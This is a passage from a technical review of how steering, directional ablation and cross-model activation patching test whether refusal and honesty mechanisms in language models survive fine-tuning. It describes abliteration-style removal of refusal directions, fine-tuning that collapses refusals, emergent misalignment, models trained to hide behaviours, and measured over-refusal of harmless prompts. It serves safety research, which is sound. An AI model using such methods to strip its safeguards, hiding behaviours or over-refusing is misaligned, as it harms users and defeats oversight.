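The old vector can work even if the changed model has lost the representation (first row). If fine-tuning erased harm recognition from the early layers but left the later ones alone, adding the old vector would supply the missing signal, and the model would refuse again. A working re-extracted vector is better evidence that the representation survived, because it works only if the changed model's own activity on harmful and harmless prompts still differs along a direction that influences refusal.

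The second row holds only if the later layers changed along with the representation. If they didn't, the old vector would keep its full slope and the new one would have a weaker effect. Steering can't resolve the case in the last row, because a vector may work through a pathway that the model no longer uses.

### Refusal vectors after preference training

*Anatomy of Post-Training* applied both vectors to several trained versions of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each began as a fine-tuned chat model and was then trained with DPO on public preference data, some of which rewards answers to harmful requests. Plain DPO made the models less safe. Over several safety tests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 15.7% to 21.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.4% to 19.7% in Tulu 3 70B.

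The team also trained versions meant to prevent this. One dropped the preference pairs that most clearly rewarded compliance. Another, called reward shaping, added each pair's refusal scores to the DPO loss. Two more steered the model during training. In the "amplification" variant, the team pushed the model towards compliance while it learned the preferred answers of selected pairs, so that the weights would have to change more to produce a refusal despite the push. In the "explaining away" variant, they pushed it towards refusal on the rejected answers, to reduce how much the weights learned to avoid refusals.

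To test the results, the team computed a refusal vector in each version of the model from 800 harmful and benign prompts and set aside 200 other prompts for steering. They steered each version with the vector from before DPO, then with its own vector, over a range of positive and negative strengths. A classifier labeled each answer for refusal and harmfulness.

The curves were S-shaped, and the two vectors produced fairly similar curves in every variant except amplification. Plain DPO had therefore made the models more compliant without making them much less responsive to the old refusal vector. This fits an overridden representation better than a lost or moved one. The evidence isn't conclusive because the team describes no control with random vectors and didn't try the new vectors in the pre-DPO model.

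After amplification, both the old vector and the one re-extracted from the changed model steered it less strongly, though the re-extracted vector weakened less. If the representation had only rotated, steering with the re-extracted vector should have worked as well as steering did before amplification. The loss appeared only for negative doses, which push towards compliance. During training, the model had to produce the preferred answers despite this same push. The paper suggests that the model learned to work around the intervention, and the one-sided loss supports this, because training taught the later layers to offset only the push towards compliance.

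A shifted baseline probably doesn't fully explain why steering looks weaker in the amplified model. A model that refuses more firmly needs stronger steering before it complies, so its response could look weaker at the doses tested. But the reward-shaped Llama model gave even fewer harmful answers than the amplified one (4.0% against 5.9%), and the vectors kept most of their effect on it.

The amplified Llama model had a flat curve but gave harmful answers far less often than the plain DPO version, so a flat curve isn't a sign of lost safety. The model was also harder to steer towards compliance, which may be desirable for a defender. In Tulu 3 70B, however, amplification barely reduced harmful answers, from 19.7% after plain DPO to 17.9%.

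### An honesty vector in a misaligned model

Herbster and colleagues tested an old vector in a model whose character had changed much more. They built the vector from 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asked about it. The system prompts differed only in a closing instruction to either report truthfully or deflect. They trained a probe on the activations, averaged over each answer, and used the probe's direction as the vector.

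They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial data, which caused emergent misalignment. They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. They used two forms of steering, intervening only at tokens that fell on the dishonest side of the probe's threshold. Target steering moves such a token to a fixed point on the honest side. Mirror steering reflects it across the threshold, and a factor can move it further.

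| Model | Honest answers on MASK | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0.0% | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 46.2% | 40.7% | 45.2 |
| Fine-tuned, target steering | 79.4% | 24.2% | 60.9 |
| Fine-tuned, mirror steering | 74.6% | 20.8% | 60.6 |

The vector came from the original model, and the team concluded that the fine-tuning "does not rotate the honesty direction". The result doesn't establish this, because they didn't re-extract the direction in the fine-tuned model, and the old vector would often still have an effect even if the direction had rotated.

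If the later layers' sensitivity rotated by an angle θ together with the representation, the old vector would keep a fraction cos θ of its slope. For 54.4 degrees, the average rotation that *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* measured for harmfulness, that fraction is 0.58, so a dose 1.7 times as large would have the same effect. After a rotation of 72 degrees, the dose would need to be 3.2 times as large. The honesty experiment steered with more than enough force to make up for such a loss. At the setting the team selected for honesty, target steering moved tokens 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer.

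The experiment does support the claim that the fine-tuned model's later layers still respond to the old vector, apparently about as well as before. In a separate run on the original model, the same vector raised honesty from 53.6% to 81.2% with target steering and to 75.5% with mirror steering. The two models' final scores are within two points of each other. But each method was tested at only one dose, so the similar scores could also mean that both models had reached a ceiling.

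Steering left the model's honesty 18 to 23 points above its original level, and the vector had a similar effect on a model that had nothing to repair. More than half of the misaligned answers also remained. Steering therefore did not repair what the fine-tuning had damaged. Most of the misalignment seems to depend on something other than a weaker honesty signal, or at least on something that this vector can't correct at this strength.

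Steering may also have raised honesty by damaging the model, because an impaired model may be worse at lying. Target steering towards honesty cut the original model's MMLU accuracy from 82.2% to 65.8%. Mirror steering cut it only to 78.9% and raised honesty nearly as much, so it is better evidence. The comparison did not include a random vector of equal strength.

The old vector also worked on a different set of fine-tuned models. AuditBench trains models to hide a behaviour and then has an investigating agent try to uncover it. The agent succeeded in about 42% to 44% of cases without steering, in 83% to 91% when it could steer the models with Herbster and colleagues' vector, and in only 35% to 39% with the benchmark's own honesty vector. This suggests that how a researcher builds and applies a vector can matter more than whether the weights have changed since.

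Some vectors lose more of their effect after fine-tuning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between related models. A vector transferred between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B produced 28% of the gain that the recipient got from its own vector. Other transfers involving base models produced between 32% and 74%.

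In *Steering Awareness* (2025), a team fine-tuned a model to notice when someone steers it, then predicted how an injected vector would change activity later in the model. Adding the change predicted from the fine-tuned model triggered detection, while the version predicted from the base model failed completely. This matches the table's second row, and the team likewise concluded that fine-tuning had redirected an existing pathway. These two cases concern mathematics and self-monitoring, so they show what can happen to a vector but not how often it happens to vectors for values.

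### Different vectors with the same effect

A vector that steers the model successfully need not be the direction the model itself uses. In the linear approximation, the effect of adding v on the refusal margin depends only on g·v, so changing v by any vector at right angles to g leaves the effect unchanged. For example, two vectors of equal length can lie at 45 degrees to g, on opposite sides of it, and steer equally well even though they are at right angles to each other. A large angle between the old direction and the re-extracted one therefore doesn't imply that steering with the old one will fail.

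In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make the stronger claim that many different vectors have the same effect on the model's whole output. They extracted two vectors for each of five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. One vector was a difference in means, and the other was the direction along which activations varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet classifiers found little difference between the texts steered with each.

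Their own measurements of the logits weaken this claim. Steering the Qwen model for truthfulness moved its next-token logits by a distance of 113. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by a further 118, so the outputs were far from identical, even if the trait classifiers scored them similarly. Similar scores from two vectors may also mean neither had much effect. The narrower point about a single outcome, such as the refusal margin, doesn't depend on these experiments.

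Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reached a similar result by varying the prompts. Seven wordings of the extraction prompts for the same behaviour gave vectors that pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well. So if a researcher uses different prompt formats for the original and changed models, the direction will appear to rotate even if the weights are the same.

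### Unreliable even without a weight change

Steering often fails even in an unaltered model. For each dataset, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) built vectors from 250 examples and tested them on 500 others. The vectors moved the average answer in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of individual answers moved the opposite way. On the six datasets that responded worst, about half did. A researcher who steers a changed model on 20 prompts could easily mistake this variation for an effect of fine-tuning. Steering the original and changed models on the same prompts and comparing the shift on each prompt would remove some of the variation.

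How well a vector works is partly predictable from the activations that produced it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, computed

SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (total variance of class 1 + total variance of class 0)

for 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety in six models. This signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. Part of the correlation may be mechanical: if the vectors keep their natural lengths, a longer one pushes further at the same α and also has a higher SNR. But a measure that ignores length, the average cosine between individual pairs' differences and the vector, predicted steerability nearly as well.

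In artificial data where the true direction was known, the SNR closely tracked how near the extracted vector came to that direction. If fine-tuning makes activations noisier, the re-extracted vector will be a poorer estimate and its curve will be flatter, even if the later layers respond exactly as before. Reporting the SNR in both models, and using more prompts where it is low, would help distinguish a poor estimate from a real loss of response.

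Steering results also vary between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and many models showed no improvement or got worse. DoLa, which favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last, raised one truthfulness score from 0.41 to 0.52 in the first Llama model but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.46 in Qwen 2 72B. None of the three methods adds a contrastive value vector, so these failures don't directly show how well such vectors work, but they do show that success in one or two models is weak evidence that a method will work in others.

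### When steering fails

A flat curve in the changed model shows that one vector, at one layer and over one range of doses, no longer moves the behaviour. Another vector might still move it. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared vectors extracted from activations with shifts trained directly to produce a behaviour, for 9 behaviours in 18 models. The trained shifts scored 0.68 on average. The best of six extracted vectors scored 0.17, even though the researchers chose it after seeing the test results.

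For bullet points, the extracted and trained vectors did almost equally well, at 0.88 and 0.89. For answering in French or like a pirate, the extracted vectors did no better than the unsteered model, although a trained shift had some effect. Tests with only the extracted vectors would have made the models seem unable to respond to steering towards these styles. It is therefore worth training a vector in the changed model before concluding that a value direction is lost. If the trained vector works, it shows that steering can still produce the behaviour, but not that the model produces it the same way on its own, since training can find a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

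A steered behaviour can also weaken while the weight edit that produced it stays almost intact. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) wrote a steering vector permanently into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. The steered behaviour partly wore off, but fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, and no more than 2% in any run. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along a random one, but almost none of that change cancelled the edit.

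The behaviour must therefore have recovered through other pathways while the edit stayed in place. Across 20 runs, the team also found no significant correlation between the recovery of the edited weights and the recovery of the behaviour, but this adds little evidence because the weights' recovery hardly varied. If fine-tuning affects a refusal direction in the same way, the old vector could remain in the weights and still work in a steering test after the model had stopped relying on it. Directional ablation tests for that reliance by removing the direction.

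## Removing a direction to see whether behaviour depends on it

If a model still refuses after a researcher removes the refusal direction from its activations, something else in the model must be able to produce refusals.

### What the test measures

Researchers usually apply the ablation formula, h − (h·v)v, at every layer and token position, because later components could otherwise write the same signal back into the residual stream. They then compare the refusal rate on harmful requests before and after ablation:

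relative drop = 1 − (refusal rate with ablation) / (refusal rate without it).

A value of 1 means all refusals disappeared, 0 means the rate stayed the same, and a negative value means refusals increased.

Removing a direction can have no effect on behaviour even if the direction perfectly separates harmful from harmless prompts. In the linear approximation from the previous section, ablation changes the refusal margin by −(h·v)(g·v), where h·v is the prompt's score on the direction and g·v is the later layers' response to it. Suppose harmful prompts score 4 and harmless ones 0. If g·v is 0.5, ablation lowers the margin on harmful prompts by 2, but if g·v is 0, the margin doesn't change. A direction with a g·v of 0 might track the topic of a request while the information that triggers refusal reaches the later layers from other token positions.

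Setting the score to zero can also do more than remove the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. If harmless prompts average 5 on v and harmful ones 9, ablation moves the harmful prompts by an average of 9, although the two classes are only 4 apart. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) found that methods that ignore an offset like the harmless average of 5 can make a model produce nonsense, while a method that accounts for it steers the same model successfully. So if fine-tuning shifts both classes along v by the same amount, the effect of ablation may change even though the distance between the classes hasn't.

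The refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed one component of the refusal direction at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, and formal refusals of harmful prompts fell from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of the answers were now deflections, which change the subject without openly refusing, and the remaining 10% were neither. The refusal rate therefore fell by 25 points if deflections count as compliance, or by 10 points if they count as refusals.

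Researchers can also remove a direction from the activations that a probe reads, without changing the model's behaviour. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) used this method to test an axis that predicts how Qwen2.5-7B prioritises values. The axis had a cosine similarity of 0.3 to 0.5 with the refusal direction, but it kept most of its predictive power after the refusal direction was removed. The axis therefore measures more than a tendency to refuse, though the test doesn't show that the model's choices depend on it.

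### The single-direction account

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used ablation to study 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and at each marker after the instruction. They chose among these candidate directions by the effects of removing and adding each one, rather than by how well it separated the two classes. The best candidate stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other change in behaviour.

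Removing the chosen direction made the models answer many harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

The team concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. The experiments support this for the prompts tested, but they don't show that refusal uses only one direction. If refusal requires several steps, such as recognising harm and then composing an apology, blocking any one of them could prevent refusal.

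### Several directions or a cone

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Directions sampled within a cone could control refusal, although the weakest became less effective as cones gained dimensions.

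The perpendicular directions that define a cone aren't necessarily independent. When the team removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, activity along the other also fell in later layers, because those layers compute new activity from what they receive. The team therefore searched for and found several directions whose activity stayed nearly the same when the others were removed. Removing more of these together from Gemma 2 2B produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means from different layers didn't increase the effect in this way. This is good evidence that the independent directions contribute separately, though optimisation may find directions that matter little in ordinary use.

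In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that one dominant direction governed refusal in Llama 3 8B after safety fine-tuning. Smaller directions represented features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories, and they strengthened or weakened the dominant one.

Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, unanswerable questions and requests that treat the model as human. The cosine similarity between any two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along almost any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, but the wording depended on the direction. For example, directions from the "human" category produced refusals that emphasised that the model isn't a person.

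The effect of ablation depended much more on the choice of direction. On a mixed set of harmful prompts, ablating a direction computed from a single category eliminated between 0% and 74% of refusals, and most such directions gave less than a quarter. Ablating a direction computed from all 11 categories eliminated 87% in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. Since this is still a single direction, a weak ablation effect may only mean that the extraction prompts were too narrow. The results for safety refusals are unclear. According to the text, they collapsed when a safety direction was removed, but in the table, removing it eliminated only 2% to 14% of refusals on the mixed set.

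More recent experiments partly support the single-direction account. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One direction controlled refusals of harmful requests nearly as well as five, and different extraction methods found different directions that worked. When the models were instructed to refuse everything, even five directions couldn't reliably control refusal. Removing them left Llama's refusals largely intact and made Qwen's answers less coherent. Removing one direction can therefore be enough to stop safety refusals, even if it isn't the only direction that works, but it may have little effect on refusals that arise for another reason.

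### Refusal after replay training

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used ablation to test whether refusal still depends on one direction after further training. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on code completion, German news summarisation and science questions in turn, with 5,000 examples per task. Even harmless training like this can weaken refusals, so they also tested replay, which mixes safety examples into the data for every task. Their replay set contained 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless ones paired with helpful answers.

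The training loss was

task loss + β × (loss on the replay answers) + α × (squared difference from the original model's logits on the replay examples).

Ordinary training sets both α and β to 0. Supervised replay sets only β to 1, so the model learns the supplied answers. Distillation sets only α to 1, so the model learns to keep its original next-token scores. The fourth condition uses both terms.

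After training, the team re-extracted each model's refusal direction from 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts, then removed that direction while the model answered 60 other harmful prompts. They measured attack success on a separate set of 240 harmful requests. The table gives averages over three task orders.

| Model | Training | Cosine with original direction | Refusal rate before ablation | Relative drop | Attack success rate |
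|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Original model | 1.000 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 52.1% |
| Mistral | Ordinary | 0.737 | 0.15 | −0.29 | 69.6% |
| Mistral | Supervised replay | 0.718 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 1.0% |
| Mistral | Distillation | 0.976 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 46.7% |
| Mistral | Both | 0.960 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 7.1% |
| Llama | Original model | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 5.8% |
| Llama | Ordinary | 0.891 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 38.3% |
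| Llama | Supervised replay | 0.827 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.2% |
| Llama | Distillation | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 4.9% |
| Llama | Both | 0.992 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.4% |

In Mistral, ordinary training and supervised replay rotated the direction by almost the same amount, about 43 and 44 degrees, but attack success rose to 69.6% after ordinary training and fell to 1.0% after supervised replay. The two new directions could be up to 87 degrees apart, because a cosine measures how far a direction has turned, not which way. A small rotation did not reliably indicate safety either. Distillation alone and the combination of both signals each kept the cosine above 0.95, but attack success was 46.7% with distillation alone and 7.1% with the combination.

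Supervised replay also made the models refuse harmless requests more often. Mistral refused 66.4% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, up from 13.0% before training.

In Llama, removing the model's own re-extracted direction eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation replay but only 6% after supervised replay. After ordinary training, removing it eliminated 65% of refusals, almost the same share as before training, although attack success had risen from 5.8% to 38.3%. The refusals that survived ordinary training therefore still depended on this direction, which fits better with training having weakened or overridden the representation than with training having replaced it.

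### When the refusal rate is already low

The relative drop of −0.29 for Mistral after ordinary training looks like a large effect, but the model refused only 15% of the prompts before ablation. If x is the refusal rate afterwards, then

1 − x/0.15 = −0.29, so x = 0.15 × 1.29 ≈ 0.19.

Ablation therefore raised the refusal rate by about 4 percentage points, not 29. On 60 prompts, refusals rose from 9 to between 11 and 12. The same 4-point rise from the original Mistral's refusal rate of 0.72 would have given a relative drop of only −0.06. These figures are approximate because the table averages three task orders.

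The sign of the effect is also uncertain. When the team repeated one task order with three random seeds, the relative drop averaged −0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.36.

Dividing by the starting refusal rate also affects comparisons between training methods. In Mistral, the relative drop was 0.19 after supervised replay and 0.32 after distillation. Multiplying by the starting refusal rates gives drops of about 19 and 22 percentage points, so most of the gap disappears. In Llama, the drops were 6 and 70 percentage points. The denominator can't have caused that difference, because both Llama models refused nearly every prompt before ablation.

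### Whether Llama's refusal mechanism was replaced

The Llama result suggests that supervised replay replaced the mechanism behind refusal. After supervised replay, the model still refused, but removing its extracted direction reduced refusals by only 6 ± 1% across seeds. The reduction was already only 3% after the first task. The same test worked in the original model, where it reduced refusals by 69%, and after distillation with the same tasks and replay prompts, where it reduced them by 69 ± 2%. In a smaller check on Gemma-2-9B, the reduction was 15% after supervised replay and 59% after distillation.

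The new direction may still contribute to refusal, however. If training greatly raised the refusal margin, ablating the new direction could remove much of that margin and the model could still refuse every prompt. Measuring the margin would show whether this happened. The ablation also leaves part of the original direction intact. The cosine between the two directions is 0.827, so the component of the original direction at right angles to the new one has length √(1 − 0.827²) ≈ 0.56. Removing the original direction from the changed model as well would test whether refusal still depends on that component.

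Another possibility is that the model now refuses by default. The ablation test cannot rule this out because it used only harmful prompts. Supervised replay had also raised Llama's refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, from 4.8% to 24.9%. If the ablated model refused ordinary harmless requests too, its refusals would no longer depend on recognising harm.

This over-refusal also complicates the extraction, because the team took its harmless extraction prompts from XSTest and the changed model probably refused some of them. The difference in means would then contain less of whatever distinguishes refusal from compliance. The new direction's good separation of the extraction prompts is only weak evidence that the extraction worked. In 4,096 dimensions, a difference in means from 112 prompts per class would separate those same prompts almost perfectly even if both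 classes were random noise with equal variance in every dimension. Real activations vary mostly along fewer dimensions, but the separation still needs to be checked on prompts that weren't used in the extraction.

Ablation may have a weak effect because the direction was taken from the wrong layer. The team always extracted Llama's direction at layer 12, following Arditi and colleagues. This was a reasonable starting point, since Joad and colleagues also chose layer 12 for ablation in the same original model after testing every layer, but it may not be the best layer after training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that directions from layers 7 to 10 had the largest effect in a 16-layer, one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Ablation also removed far fewer refusals after that model's supervised fine-tuning than after its later training stages, although the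 directions were closely aligned across these stages. A weak effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the direction has changed.

**The direction may have been extracted at the wrong token position.** The Llama direction came from the marker that closes the user's turn, four tokens before the end of the input. Zhao and colleagues found that activity can reflect harmfulness at one position and refusal at another. If supervised replay caused the refusal signal to form at a later token, the extracted direction might mostly represent harmfulness or topic. Ablating it, even at every position, wouldn't remove a refusal signal that lies along a different direction.

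**Several directions.** Refusal may have spread over more directions than one ablation can remove. Labunets links this to how the refusals in the training data begin. If most of them start with the same token, training pushes the model's activations in similar ways. For the matrix of first tokens that the model learns to produce,

stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common first token),

where the stable rank is roughly the number of directions that matter. It is 1 if every refusal starts the same way and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. Labunets trained OLMo to refuse 40 chemistry questions with between 1 and 16 different openings, and compared the resulting models once each refused about 60% of them. With more varied openings, removing one direction stopped fewer refusals.

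This could explain the contrast in Llama. Supervised replay trained the model on refusals from the WildJailbreak dataset, while distillation trained it to keep its own next-token scores. Labunets drew sets of WildJailbreak refusals with up to 16 different openings, and the openings of OLMo's own answers to the same prompts varied much less. This remains a hypothesis for Llama, since these experiments used one small model.

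In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tried to protect three Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models against ablation by training them on long refusals that describe the topic neutrally, decline to help and explain why. They then searched across layers and positions for the single direction whose removal reduced refusals most while keeping answers reasonably coherent. Removing it cut refusal rates from 93–100% to 14–21% in the standard models, but only from 100% to 91–97% in the models trained on long refusals.

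A badly chosen layer or position is therefore unlikely to explain that result. The remaining explanations are that the behaviour depends on several directions or that training replaced the mechanism. In the same models, the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was also a poor guide to how much refusal depended on the direction. Before ablation, this distance was 74.6 in the Llama 2 model trained on long refusals and 112.0 in the standard one, yet ablation removed most of the standard model's refusals. However, long refusals differ from the ones in the replay study, so the search would have to be repeated in the replay-trained Llama.

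Ruellan and Benavides-Prado call for tests across layers and with several directions. If removing a few re-extracted directions together stopped the refusals, the representation would have spread rather than fallen out of use. If refusals continued, it would be more likely that something else had replaced it. The test would also need to track coherence and compare the result with removing the same number of random directions, because Wang and colleagues found that removing three or more directions from Qwen2.5-3B began to damage its answers. Even a clear result would only show what refusal no longer depends on. Patching activations from the original model into the changed one can help locate what now produces refusal.

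## Patching activations between the original and the changed model

Researchers first patched activations between two runs of the same model and later adapted the method to compare an original model with a changed one.

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* used a form of patching called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher stores every activation.
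2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually fails to predict "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts one stored activation back and lets the model compute everything after it.

The effect of that activation is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token, ten layers at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The noise had to be strong, because weak noise barely damaged the prediction and left little to restore.

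Restoring late layers at the last token of the prompt also had a large effect, which the paper calls unsurprising. The model computes its next token from the last layer's vector at that position, so restoring this vector always brings back the full clean prediction and doesn't show where the model looked up the fact. Patching between two models has the same problem.

### From two prompts to two models

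Cross-model patching doesn't require adding noise, because the two models already have different weights. It copies an activation from one model, the donor, into the other, the recipient. Copying from the original model into the changed one tests whether the activation can restore the old behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether the changed model's activation can break that behaviour.

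If m is the refusal margin, the normalised effect of a patch is

effect = (m(patched) − m(recipient)) / (m(donor) − m(recipient)).

An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the recipient's margin now equals the donor's. Suppose the changed model has a margin of −2 and the original a margin of +3. Copying one activation from the original into the changed model raises its margin to −1. The effect is

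(−1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 1/5 = 0.2.

The patch closes a fifth of the gap, but the margin is still negative, so the changed model still starts its answer by complying.

The two directions can give different results. If copying the same activation from the changed model into the original lowers the margin from 3 to 0, the effect is (0 − 3) / (−2 − 3) = 0.6. The results could differ if refusal takes several steps and fine-tuning damaged more than one of them, because breaking any step stops the refusal and repairing only one leaves the others broken.

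*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and called it cross-model activation patching. The researchers gave descriptions of seven boxes to Llama-7B and to two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic, then asked what one of the boxes contained. The original model was right 66% of the time, and the fine-tuned versions 82%. They found 72 attention heads that could do the task by themselves in the original model. The same heads reached 88% to 89% of the arithmetic models' full accuracy when run alone in those models.

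They then copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into the original. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the answer raised the original model's accuracy to the fine-tuned level, but this partly reflects where those heads sit, since they act directly on the output. Patching earlier heads, which pass on the position of the right box, also improved accuracy substantially. This result is more informative because it shows that the original model's later layers could use what the fine-tuned heads had produced, although fine-tuning might have changed how the heads encode it. The team concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism. However, box-tracking is a capability, and a value may change in a different way.

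### Harmless training that breaks refusals

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, applied cross-model patching to refusal. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 harmful prompts with explicit refusals, which lowered its attack success rate to 0%. They then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions, and the attack success rate rose to 59.6%.

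The collapse also occurred in two other models. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 67.5% in a Qwen2.5-7B model with the same safety training, and from 0% to 67.0% in a Llama model made safe with DPO. Choosing examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety didn't prevent the collapse. In the main Llama model, two ways of choosing such examples gave attack success rates of 54.6% and 70.6%, while random examples in the same comparison gave 63.4%.

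Guo and colleagues argue that the model still represents harm, but that this information no longer leads to a refusal. In this report's terms, refusal has been overridden. They contrast the collapse in refusal with a milder loss of general ability. The contrast is clear in Qwen, whose score on the MMLU knowledge test fell only from 73.7% to 68.7%. Llama's score fell from 63.1% to 47.2%, so the training damaged much more than refusal in that model.

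### Reading the answer at every layer

To follow the decision through the network, Guo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the residual stream at the position that produces the first token of the answer. They treated each layer's vector as if it were the last:

z(ℓ) = W norm(h(ℓ)),

where h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, norm is the model's final rescaling step and W is the matrix that produces the logits. The scores of refusal and compliance tokens then give a refusal margin for every layer.

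In the safety-trained model, the refusal score grew through the late layers and overtook the compliance score near the output. After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the refusal score never overtook it. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusal signal survived.

The growth of the refusal score is weak evidence for that. Only differences between logits affect the model's probabilities, so a score that rises along with many others has no effect on the output. Words that can open a refusal may also become more likely in late layers simply because they are common ways to start an answer. The team ran the logit lens only on harmful prompts. Also running it on harmless ones would show whether the refusal score still depends on the prompt being harmful. The logit lens can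 also miss information in earlier layers that the model encodes in a form the final matrix doesn't decode.

### Curvature in the last layer

The team also measured how sensitive the model's answers are to changes in its weights, rather than its activations. For a harmful prompt x with a refusal y, let g be the gradient of log π(y|x) with respect to the weights in one matrix. The average of ggᵀ over many prompts estimates the Fisher information matrix. Its largest eigenvalue λ gives the sensitivity to small weight changes in the direction that affects the answers most. Moving the weights a small distance s in that direction changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of roughly ½λs².

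Guo and colleagues estimated the sensitivity λ from 100 harmful prompts with refusals. The harmless fine-tuning multiplied λ by 11.2 in the matrix that writes the last layer's MLP output to the residual stream, but lowered it in the middle layers. For comparison, they trained a model on science questions and then gave it the same harmless fine-tuning, which multiplied λ on the science questions by only 1.2 in the last layer. They conclude that the fine-tuning made the end of the refusal pathway fragile.

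The lost refusals could instead have caused the rise. When a model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p. This gradient is 0.01 when the model gives a refusal token 99% probability, and 0.5 when it gives the token 50%. The Fisher estimate uses squared gradients, so this factor alone could grow 2,500 times. The science model still answered most questions correctly after fine-tuning, which would keep its gradients smaller. But the lost refusals can't fully explain the rise, because the same output error affects the gradients of every layer, and the middle layers became less sensitive.

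The timing is also a problem for the explanation. Safety training had lowered λ by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers, so by the formula above, small weight changes should have affected refusals very little. Guo and colleagues measured the high curvature after refusals had collapsed. The curvature could explain the start of the collapse only if it rose within the first few training steps. Measurements at intermediate checkpoints could test this.

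### What a final-layer patch can locate

Guo and colleagues patched the whole residual stream at the first answer position, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. The reverse patch turned the safety-trained model's margin negative. They conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

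The 96.9% effect can't establish this. The team replaced the output of the last layer, and only the rescaling step and the matrix W come after it, so the first token's logits depend only on the replaced vector and those two parts. If fine-tuning had left the two parts unchanged, the effect would have been exactly 100%, wherever in the network the damage was. Small changes to them probably account for the missing 3.1%. The reverse patch also succeeds because so little of the network comes after the replaced vector.

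The layers before the last are more informative. Imagine two fine-tuned versions of a 32-layer model. In one, fine-tuning changed only the processing in the first eight layers, at the answer position. In the other, it changed only the last layer. Patching from the original would give these effects:

| What fine-tuning changed | Patch after layer 8 | After layer 16 | After layer 31 | After layer 32 |
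|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 to 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both rows end at 1, so the last column can't tell the two models apart. The layer at which the effect rises can.

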